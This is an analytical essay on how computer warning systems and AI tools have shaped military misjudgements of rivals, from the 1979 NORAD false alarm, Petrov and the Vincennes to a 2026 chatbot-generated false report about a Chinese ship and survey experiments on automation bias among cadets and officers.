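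In *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, Colom Piella (2024) most directly challenges the idea that a computer nearly caused a war. Using East German files, he argues that RYAN began in 1979 as a project to test whether computers could help with intelligence analysis, and did not start operating until 1984. If so, it could not have reported an attack in November 1983. Other documents fit his dates. A Stasi (1984) note from August of that year describes the KGB's detection system as new, and a KGB catalogue of warning signs in the Wilson Center Digital Archive dates from November 1984. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, called RYAN a costly waste of time.

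The Soviet files remain closed, so this evidence is indirect. Agents could also have collected signs before the computer was ready to process them, and Gordievsky received his first instructions in February 1983. Colom Piella accepts that Soviet forces made strange movements during Able Archer that no one has satisfactorily explained, but he denies that RYAN was the cause. His case weakens the story that a computer frightened the Kremlin into an alert. Much of that story comes from Gordievsky, whose reports Britain shared with Washington, so British and American accounts agree partly because both rely on him. RYAN's circular search for signs was a design flaw, but its effect on Soviet decisions that November is unproven.

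American analysts may have made a serious misjudgement in which computers played no part. In two 1984 estimates, they stated confidently that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of war. The advisory board complained that the analysts had defended one interpretation and explained away the facts that did not fit. It wanted them to set out three interpretations: propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin, and real fear. They would give each one weight for its likelihood and another for the harm of wrongly rejecting it. They could then have thought real fear unlikely and still advised more caution over exercises. The board admitted that some of its confidence came from information that nobody had in 1984.

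### A simulated attack and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed Soviet missiles on their way. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The attack was a simulation. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed to the live displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. Press reports instead blamed someone for loading an exercise tape into the wrong computer, and many accounts still do.

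Officers doubted the warning almost at once. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes this partly to low tension between the superpowers, although the National Security Archive describes relations as already difficult. Three command centres showed the same attack, but all of them were receiving it from NORAD's computers, so their agreement was no stronger evidence than a single display. Checking the radars and satellites directly was more useful, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that they showed no sign of an attack.

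According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, an American diplomatic account from the time put the delay at under six minutes and said that no strategic nuclear unit had raised its alert. PBS, however, reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings. The diplomats had an interest in reassuring people, and the political scientist Scott Sagan found an error in a similar message they sent to NATO allies. The Eurasia Review article also proposes permanent labels for exercise data.

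Ten fighters and the aircraft from which the president would have directed a nuclear war took off before the alarm was over. The president was not aboard. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow answered that its concern was natural and that it had not meant to start an argument. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the American reply insulting. He also said that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence", and the published record contains little more precise information about how often they happened.

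Seven months later the computers produced another false warning. NORAD routinely sent out messages giving the number of missiles launched, normally zero. On 3 June 1980 some of the zeros became twos, so the messages reported 2 and then 200 missiles from submarines. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip and the design of the messages. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors again showed nothing unusual. In the Pacific, an airborne command post took off after officers had established that the alarm was false, and stayed up for several hours. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the error returned on 6 June, the day it was written, while NORAD was trying to find the fault, and that some crews started their engines again.

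During one of these alarms, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at three in the morning and was told that 250 Soviet missiles were coming. A second call raised the number to 2,200. He was about to wake the president when a third call told him that other warning systems showed no launches. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, published the story, and the National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979. Others dispute that date, and the alarm of 3 June 1980 fits the hour better because it came in the early morning.

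Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect more malfunctions but assured him that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. Those safeguards had worked, though in favourable conditions. Sagan has pointed out that officers might have reacted differently if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that day, or if the two countries had been in a political crisis. Either would have made a real attack seem more plausible, and a missile test would also have shown up on the sensors. Before the 1979 alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds. It got one after the alarms of June 1980.

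### Stanislav Petrov's decision

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow when its computer reported a missile launched from the United States, followed by four more. The warning came from Oko, the Soviet network of early-warning satellites. The political situation was not reassuring this time, since Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner only three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*.

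Petrov believed that a real American attack would be massive, so five missiles made no sense to him as the start of a war. The satellite system was also new, and he did not fully trust it. Soviet radars could in principle check the report, but only after any missiles had risen above the horizon, so he had to judge it before then. He decided that it was a false alarm. According to RFE/RL, he later told reporters that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellite warning, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed.

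Petrov's first two reasons were good, and another officer could have examined them. His belief that any attack would be massive helped him correct the machine because it happened to fit this case. But Soviet leaders that autumn also feared a smaller strike aimed at killing them before they could respond, and an officer certain of the same belief might have dismissed a warning of that strike as well.

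No one can know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though he is often credited with doing so. He could not launch missiles himself, and superiors who received his warning might have waited for radar confirmation. Accounts of the night depend heavily on interviews he gave years later. His superiors questioned him, praised him, and then reprimanded him over his paperwork. He thought the system's faults had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. Whatever the motive, the reprimand gave other officers little encouragement to question a computer warning.

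### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system whose radar and computers can track many aircraft at once. Its tapes show the airliner climbing steadily until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet, but the crew in the control room had been reporting an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

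Most of the public information about the shootdown comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The American military was investigating itself and did not have the airliner's flight recorders. But its altitude findings are hard to dismiss as self-serving, because they contradict the Vincennes's crew, and a second American ship, the frigate Sides, also tracked the aircraft as climbing.

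The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Their ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, it had received intelligence warnings of trouble around the Fourth of July, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The airliner took off from there 27 minutes late. American ships in the Gulf had also issued 150 radio challenges in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the region every week, and crews rarely had to challenge them. A sailor who judged by past challenges would therefore have greatly underestimated the chance that an unknown aircraft was an airliner.

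The crew's first mistake was to identify the airliner as an F-14. A crew member selected the airliner on a device that reads the codes aircraft transmit, but the device kept receiving signals from near the airport as the airliner flew away. It picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and he announced an F-14. Someone then added that label to the airliner's track on the large display screens. The main computer had never matched the military code to the airliner, but anyone looking at the screens saw "F-14" beside real radar data.

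The second mistake came in the half-minute before the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire, when a petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts evidence to fit what he expects. Fogarty also considered that the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or called out ranges that others heard as altitudes.

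The large screens could not show altitude, but the officer who advised Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on a console in front of him. He passed on the report that the aircraft was descending without glancing at the console. He explained that he had worked with the men who reported it and had no reason to doubt them. Three others supported the report, though it is unclear whether they had reached that view independently. One officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the Sides, two crew members concluded that it was a civilian flight. They said they had told an officer, but he did not remember hearing it.

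Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. His superiors disagreed about how much the false report that the aircraft was descending mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft was still approaching, was not answering warnings, and could have attacked from its true height. Crowe also pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Correct data would have removed one false sign of an attack, but he would still have had to guess what the aircraft was and what its pilot intended.

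The government then repeated the crew's errors in public. In his first public account, Crowe said the aircraft was diving, flying too fast for an airliner and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's inquiry contradicted all three claims. Fogarty recommended finding a way to make the code reader follow the selected aircraft, and redesigning the large screens so that they could display altitude. Crowe suggested that they might also show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

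## Reports from armed forces and intelligence agencies that use AI now

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying nuclear weapons components. The false claim came from a language-model chatbot. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September. It is probably the clearest public example so far of a language model leading a military to misjudge a rival.

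### The Chinese ship

A US special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which relays CNN's account, says that the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the material on board. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, then sent it out. Armed troops got ready to board, and aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that the claim came from a chatbot, and called off the boarding. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the ship continued its voyage.

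CNN's story relied on four unnamed sources. Two of them described the preparations to board and two said planes were in the air, according to the text quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* notes that CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

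Many outlets repeated the story, but all of them relied on CNN, so their coverage does not confirm it. Some made it more dramatic. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes the planned boarding as an attack, and The New Republic says the report almost started World War III. An armed boarding would have caused a serious quarrel with China, but nobody can say whether it would have caused a war.

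Several checks could have stopped the false claim earlier. The analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the intelligence that prompted the question, and either did not do so or missed the error. A colleague could have reviewed the report before it went out, but TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information about what verification it went through. The report could have stated that a chatbot had identified the cargo. It apparently did not, since officials discovered this only later, and its formatting made it look like any other report. Commanders could have asked for separate evidence of the cargo before sending up aircraft. Tracing the claim back to its origin, one of the oldest remedies in analytic tradecraft, finally stopped it.

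If officials made that check when they did because every boarding requires one, the system worked as designed, though late. If they made it only because somebody had a doubt, the next false report may go undetected. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching them. It probably also helped that the target was slow. A cargo ship can take days to cross a sea, whereas the captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes to decide.

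A chatbot's finding that a ship is carrying nuclear components is doubtful even when the chatbot is usually right, because such cargo is rare. If one ship in 10,000 carried nuclear components and the chatbot misread one harmless manifest in 1,000, a search of 10,000 ships would produce about ten false discoveries and at most one true one. The claim also matched American officials' worries in the spring of 2026, since they were fighting a war over Iran's nuclear ambitions.

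People have made the same kind of mistake without software. In 1993 the United States said that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such ingredients. A chatbot may make a false accusation like this easier to produce, because with one a single analyst can write a polished report drawing on several kinds of intelligence without consulting the specialists who know how far to trust each kind.

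### How many people use these tools

The number of such errors depends partly on how many people use language models for intelligence work. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy" and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". According to a memo quoted by Hindustan Times, the department planned to give its three million civilian and military personnel leading American models at every level of classification. The department's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.3 million users within five months, according to TechRadar.

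That figure counts the people who have access to the platform and have tried it, but we can infer little from it about what they use it for. They wrote "tens of millions" of prompts in total, or roughly 15 to 70 each over the five months, which is a few a week at most. Much of this was probably paperwork. But the analyst in the ship case also used AI for paperwork, and the formatting helped a false claim pass as a finished report.

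Smaller groups use AI for work closer to reading an adversary. The Maven programme began as software for finding objects in images, and its tools now help officers find and choose targets. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports that the version run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, had 20,000 active users in May 2025. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes a trial in which Marines aboard three ships in the Pacific used generative AI to sort foreign intelligence and alert their superiors to local threats.

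China's armed forces want similar tools. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024, covering AI for command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. These requests show what the PLA hopes to buy, but not whether a supplier delivered it, whether it works, or what the PLA buys in secret.

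Recorded Future (2025), a security company, found that Chinese military writers discuss both the benefits and the risks of generative AI for intelligence. It judged that the army and its suppliers were probably prioritising models trained specifically for intelligence tasks, because they had recognised the limits of general-purpose ones.

### Raven Sentry and warnings of Taliban attacks

The most detailed report of a benefit concerns Raven Sentry, a tool that American intelligence officers developed from 2019 to warn of insurgent attacks on Afghan government centres. Colonel Thomas Spahr described it in a 2024 article in the US Army War College journal *Parameters*. American troops were leaving, so the officers expected to have fewer people and sensors of their own. They trained the software on past attacks, some from the Soviet war of the 1980s, because insurgents often returned to the same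 places at the same times of year. The software combined this history with weather data, news, social media and commercial satellite images, and analysts could then look more closely at the places it flagged.

Spahr reported that by October 2020 the tool was about 70 per cent accurate, roughly as good as human analysts but much faster. According to *The Economist*, this meant that when the software gave its highest rating, an 80 to 90 per cent chance of an attack, an attack followed about 70 per cent of the time. The tool was therefore useful, but its highest rating overstated the chance of an attack, and an officer who took the percentages literally would have expected too many. The 70 per cent figure does not account for attacks that the software missed.

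A true warning can also look like a false alarm, because insurgents may call off an attack if soldiers reinforce the town after the warning. The scholar Michael Handel called this the paradox of the self-negating prophecy. It could have made Raven Sentry look less accurate than it was. On the other hand, Spahr had served on the intelligence staff in Kabul and was not an outside examiner. The project ended with the American withdrawal in 2021, before anyone could test it for long.

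Even if accurate, the result does not transfer easily to a crisis between states. Insurgents attacked somewhere in Afghanistan almost every day, so the software had many examples to learn from, and its users found out within days whether a warning was right. Raven Sentry also estimated where and when a known enemy, the Taliban, would strike, which is much easier than deciding whether a rival government wants a war.

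### What AI may have clarified between India and Pakistan

*GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* mentions reports that analytic tools clarified activity at Pakistani military bases during a recent crisis with India, making it less likely that someone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations. If the reports are accurate, this is a case of a machine correcting the kind of misreading that can cause inadvertent escalation.

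But Johnson's article describes the episode in a single sentence, without naming the tools or the people who used them. The episode would count as a correction only if an official had feared nuclear preparations, the analysis changed the official's mind, and the movements really were routine. Without evidence of the first two, the tools may only have confirmed what everyone already thought. "Analytic tools" could also mean anything from a language model to ordinary software for comparing satellite photographs.

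The Defense Post's *AI Gives India 94% Precision Edge in Operation Sindoor* reports an Indian general's statement that, in the fighting of May 2025, AI using 26 years of data helped the army identify and target Pakistani equipment with more than 94 per cent accuracy. The figure could mean that 94 per cent of the predicted positions held a weapon, or that the army found 94 per cent of the weapons. In either case, it measures how well the army located guns and missile units and doesn't show whether AI helped it judge Pakistan's intentions.

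AI also added to the confusion. A paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, as summarised by The Tribune, warned that AI-generated disinformation had affected the conflict and that the fighting could have "easily spiralled". Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) found that false information had reached unprecedented levels and still obscured what had happened. Its researchers, writing within weeks of the ceasefire, had more time to assess the evidence than any minister had during the fighting. A tool that clarifies satellite images is valuable in such conditions, but one that draws on news and social media may repeat false information.

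### The forecast of Russia's invasion

Some companies say their software can predict what a rival will do. According to Fortune (2024), the American contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine with 80 per cent certainty, four months in advance, for an unnamed US government client. Rhombus also says it alerts government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches and Chinese space operations, but will not name those customers.

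This claim comes from a company with a product to sell, and outsiders cannot check it without the original forecast and its date. Even if it is true, one success is weak evidence of the software's accuracy, because 80 per cent forecasts should be wrong one time in five, and only a long series can show whether they are. If the company gave an 80 per cent chance to 20 events and only five happened, it could still truthfully advertise five correct predictions.

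The client also had other sources. American intelligence agencies were already worried about Russia's plans in late October 2021, four months before the invasion, and in early November President Biden sent the director of the CIA to Moscow to warn against an attack. If the software worked from the same reports of troop movements, its forecast added little to what the agencies already knew.

More warning would not necessarily have convinced the doubters. The United States shared much of its intelligence with France and Germany, where many officials still did not expect a full invasion, partly because they thought it would do Russia too much harm. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. The doubters could also see the troops, but they misjudged how much harm to Russia Putin would accept. A figure of 80 per cent might have changed their minds if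 it had come with evidence on that point, but the public account does not include the basis for the figure.

### Finding targets and judging resolve in Iran

The Iran war shows that a military can be good at finding an enemy's forces and still misjudge the enemy. American officers used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to pick priority targets and help choose weapons. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Nearly nine months later, Khamenei's son led the country, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few crews dared to take oil tankers through the Strait of Hormuz.

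Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of the strikes for military victory. In his view, the targeting systems did not address whether more strikes would bring success. Other former officials said that the software had largely done what it was designed to do. On this account, leaders misjudged Iran's resolve because they treated the systems' output about targets as evidence of how much Iran would endure.

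Feldstein's explanation is plausible but hard to test. Governments expected short wars long before they had computers, and nobody has published the estimates of Iranian resolve that American leaders saw before they attacked. Officials may have believed from the start that Iran would give way, and cited the target counts afterwards. Showing that the software encouraged the mistake would require evidence that officials became more optimistic as the number of targets rose.

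### Israel's surprise on 7 October 2023

Writers who blame technology for misjudgement most often cite Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people. Israel monitored Gaza through intercepted communications, drones and a new barrier fitted with cameras, sensors and remotely operated guns. Hamas used small drones to knock out cameras, communications towers and guns, then broke through the barrier in many places. The damage explains why the army was slow to respond that morning, but not why it had expected no attack.

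*The Washington Post* reported in December 2024 that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for Israel, had put great effort into AI before Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Two former senior commanders told the paper that this focus was a significant reason for the surprise. They said the unit gave too much weight to technical findings and made it harder for analysts to take warnings to senior commanders. If they are right, the focus on AI did harm by changing whose views reached commanders, even if the software made no errors.

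The rival explanation is that Israeli leaders held a fixed belief that Hamas had no interest in a major war and valued the work permits and Qatari money that kept Gaza quiet. *The New York Times* reported in late 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year earlier. They called the roughly 40-page document "Jericho Wall" and judged the plan beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that Hamas had rehearsed a very similar attack, and a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, also blamed mistaken assumptions about what Hamas wanted and could do.

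The belief explains some facts that the argument about technology does not. Israel had the plan and an analyst who understood it, so neither a shortage of information nor a lack of human insight can fully explain the failure. *The New York Times* reported that Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas fighters' handheld radios a year before the attack because it considered this a waste of effort. That decision reduced technical collection, and it makes sense if officers already believed that the fighters had nothing important to say.

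Israel had made this kind of mistake before, without AI. In October 1973 its intelligence chiefs were convinced that Egypt would not attack until it had better aircraft and missiles, and they explained away the preparations they could see. Technology may still have strengthened the belief in 2023 that Hamas would not attempt a mass assault. If officers trusted the barrier to stop such an assault, they had less reason to expect one or to worry if it came. The two explanations therefore overlap, but the belief more directly influenced how officers read the warnings.

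Those warnings look stronger in hindsight than they were. On the night before the attack, Israeli intelligence noticed that Hamas members had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Officers discussed this and other signs, but thought an exercise or a small raid was more likely than a war. They said they had seen similar signs before and no attack had followed. A program trained on those earlier occasions would probably have reassured them too. There is no public evidence that any AI system gave a reassuring estimate that night, so the case supports a warning about organisations' reliance on technology more than a warning about machine judgement.

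### How secrecy distorts the record

Somebody chose to release each of these reports. Companies publicise successes that may win customers, and armed forces publicise figures that may impress an enemy or a legislature. The Chinese company MizarVision claims on its website that it spotted the American build-up "months in advance" of the operation to capture Venezuela's president. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the company discloses neither its customers nor its data sources. The company has no obvious reason to list the build-ups it missed, or those it found that led to nothing.

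The number of targets a government says it struck does not show how many the military had identified correctly. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, all of which the White House called legitimate. It also cites a *New York Times* report that American investigators had found the United States responsible for bombing a school on the first day of the war, killing more than 170 people. Whether software played any part in that strike is a separate question.

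Leaks distort the record the other way, toward failures. Officials who worry about the rapid adoption of AI have a reason to tell a reporter about a chatbot that nearly caused a clash with China. Routine successes, such as a chatbot correctly answering an analyst's question about a ship, don't get leaked. If a tool's output persuaded a commander not to order a needless alert, that might also stay secret for years, because revealing it would show the rival what the tool can detect.

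These biases cannot be assumed to cancel out, because nobody knows how large each one is. The ship case could have occurred whether one in a hundred AI-assisted reports contains a serious error or one in a million does. To judge whether AI makes misreadings more common, an agency would have to compare the share of its AI-assisted reports that contained serious errors with the share among reports on similar subjects that analysts wrote without AI. It would also have to include errors that colleagues caught before a report went out, since otherwise a careful office that finds many mistakes would look worse than a careless one that finds none. An agency could do this in secret and publish only the totals, but none has done so.

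## Survey experiments on trust in machine advice and on reactions to an adversary's machines

Leaks and company announcements cannot show how often people trust machines too much, because somebody chose which cases to publicise. In a survey experiment, researchers give many people the same story except for one fact, such as whether a person or a program analysed the intelligence. They assign the versions at random, so a clear difference in the answers must come from that fact.

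The surveys record only what participants say they would do. Each participant decides alone, in a few minutes, and the choice has no consequences. An officer in a real crisis may have a superior who already believes the machine, colleagues to argue with, and secret reports that make its answer more or less plausible. The officer may also be frightened, and will have to answer for the result. Any of these could strengthen, weaken or reverse an effect found in a survey. The field is also small, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz co-wrote four of its main studies.

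### Advice on whether an aircraft is hostile

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. A teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. They also read that the teammate had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through both. The experiment actually assigned correct or incorrect advice at random.

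The people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after seeing the algorithm's advice. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with more background, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, complete beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and experts know when to check it.

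The figure for experts is the least certain because the sample contained few experts. About three-quarters of participants scored below a third of the maximum for AI background, and only 25 answered both AI quiz questions correctly.

Other factors mattered about as much. People who had identified every aircraft correctly in five practice rounds changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right. Making the rounds harder by showing less of the aircraft raised the rate by three or four percentage points, while describing the adviser as well tested raised it by only about two. People were most persuaded by an adviser described as a well-tested human, but they preferred a half-trained algorithm to a half-trained human.

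It is less clear how much of this was automation bias. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. It is reasonable for someone who is guessing to accept a tested adviser's answer, and the description gave no hint that the advice was no better than chance. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence of who follows a machine's advice than of who relies on it too much.

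### Cadets and senior officers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, they estimated that the cadets followed the algorithm's wrong advice 8 per cent of the time and the survey group 18 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

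If anything, this understates the gap. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. The cadets answered 77 per cent correctly during practice, against 52 per cent for the public, so they had more chances to be misled.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but accept that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and the cadets who took part were volunteers. The public also took the test in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had become common. A group of ordinary students tested in 2025 would have been a better comparison.

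A second finding is less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that both groups were more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. They say they counted only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. But advice that is right half the time should contradict only about half of first answers, and they counted 1,592 rounds for the public, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (702 people played five rounds each, with AI advice in 45 per cent, which gives about 1,580). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer when the algorithm agreed was counted as rejecting correct advice. The true rate of algorithm aversion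 could be much lower, and it could differ between the two groups.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology used in a large war against an equally strong adversary, and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions varied nine features at random, so he could estimate each one's effect. Trust, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.31 lower at the highest level of civilian deaths than at the lowest. The greatest precision raised trust by 0.11 and international regulation raised it by 0.09, while letting the machine act without human control lowered it by 0.09. Whether China, France or Saudi Arabia also had the technology made no clear difference.

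Officers surveyed for *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) gave most versions of the technology an average rating between 0.6 and 0.7, which is mild trust, although Lushenko wrote that service members question the merits of working with machines. The descriptions they read included how many civilians the technology would kill, which nobody knows beforehand. The survey covered a technology that soldiers use in a war, not estimates of what a rival intends, though Lushenko argues that attitudes to AI on the battlefield carry over to advice on strategy.

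The officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, by 0.07. This seems reasonable, since collecting intelligence does not directly kill anyone. But many misreadings begin in intelligence work, as with the false report about the Chinese ship, and officers may check a tool less than they should because it is not a weapon.

### Why people both over-trust and under-trust machines

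Automation bias and algorithm aversion are mistakes about particular pieces of advice, so one person can make both. An analyst who has studied landing ships for twenty years may overrule a classifier that identifies them better than she does, yet accept whatever the software suggests when she is asked at three in the morning about a submarine whose sound is new to her.

In the aircraft experiments, people took more advice when the task was harder and less when they had done well in practice. The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate, because the harder rounds hid more of the aircraft and always came after the easier ones, when participants may have been tired. Decisions in a crisis are usually both difficult and rushed, so officers may rely most on a machine's advice when it is hardest for them to check.

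Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators of a warning system that has been right for ten years may therefore be badly prepared for its first serious mistake.

Telling officers to trust machines less would make them accept less bad advice but also reject more good advice. Telling them how well engineers have tested a particular machine might reduce both mistakes. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, and cared little whether it was a human or an algorithm. The young members of the public responded almost the same way to tested and untested advisers. But the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other,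 so the experiment could not show whether paying attention to the description improves judgement.

Participants also either received some kind of alert or suggestion or had no chance to revise their answer, so the experiment could not measure what happens when a machine gives no alert and its operator assumes that nothing is wrong. That may be the more dangerous form of automation bias for a government worried about surprise attack.

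It can be hard to tell which mistake someone made, even after an investigation. Kahn and colleagues describe the Vincennes shootdown as algorithm aversion, saying that the crew rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. But the American investigation found only that Aegis had tracked the aircraft's altitude correctly, and the officer who passed on the false report of a descent was trusting his colleagues rather than rejecting the computer. The crew member who accepted the stray military code came closer to automation bias.

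### Acting on a machine's analysis of a rival

Deciding whether a government wants war is very different from identifying an aircraft by its tail. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) came closer to that decision, with two survey experiments in which American national security experts considered crises between states. In one, the experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had.

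This caution would help if the intelligence were a false alarm, since a doubtful leader is less likely to start a spiral, but it would do harm if the attack were real. The experts treated the two sources differently, but their answers don't show whether they were wrong to do so. They would be right to hesitate if the program were less accurate than the human analysts, but if it were just as accurate, they would be discounting good evidence, which is algorithm aversion.

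The effect also depends on people knowing that a machine was involved. Everyone in the experiment knew who or what had done the analysis, but the officials who prepared to board the Chinese ship learned of the chatbot only at the last moment. A label saying that AI wrote the report might have made them pause sooner. Such a label might equally lead officials to ignore a correct report, so it would work best alongside a record of how often such reports are right.

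*AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, reports evidence of the opposite tendency, automation bias, in a survey experiment that put participants in a position like Stanislav Petrov's with an AI system to advise them. The two results need not conflict, because the experts were considering military action with some knowledge of the subject, while a person facing a sudden missile warning has little to go on except the machine. A student project is thin evidence, though, and a questionnaire does not reproduce the pressure Petrov was under.

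### When a rival's machine kills by accident

In the other experiment by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, the experts considered an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. They thought the accident more deserving of retaliation when the weapon used AI than when only human operators were involved.

This could make inadvertent escalation more likely, but it is not obviously a misperception. Some experts may have suspected that an AI weapon's "accident" was deliberate, which would be a misjudgement of intent if the accident was genuine. Others may have believed it was an accident but blamed the rival for using such a weapon at all. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* favours the second explanation and attributes the retaliation mostly to a wish to "punish the rival for delegating lethal decision-making to a machine".

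Suspicion and blame call for different remedies. If the problem is suspicion, a rival could help by quickly sharing the weapon's records or inviting an inspection. If it is blame, proof that the software malfunctioned might make things worse, since it would confirm that the rival had sent out a weapon it could not control. A government may be mistaken if it expects its AI accidents to be forgiven as human ones sometimes are.

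Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University studied how security and emergency-management professionals responded to simulated attacks. According to the VCU Wilder School, they hesitated more and doubted their own abilities more when the attack was completely AI-driven than when it came from human hackers, with or without AI assistance. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Machine Problem* (2025) adds that training affected how such professionals responded, but did much less to encourage prudence among those who thought AI could fully replace them at work.

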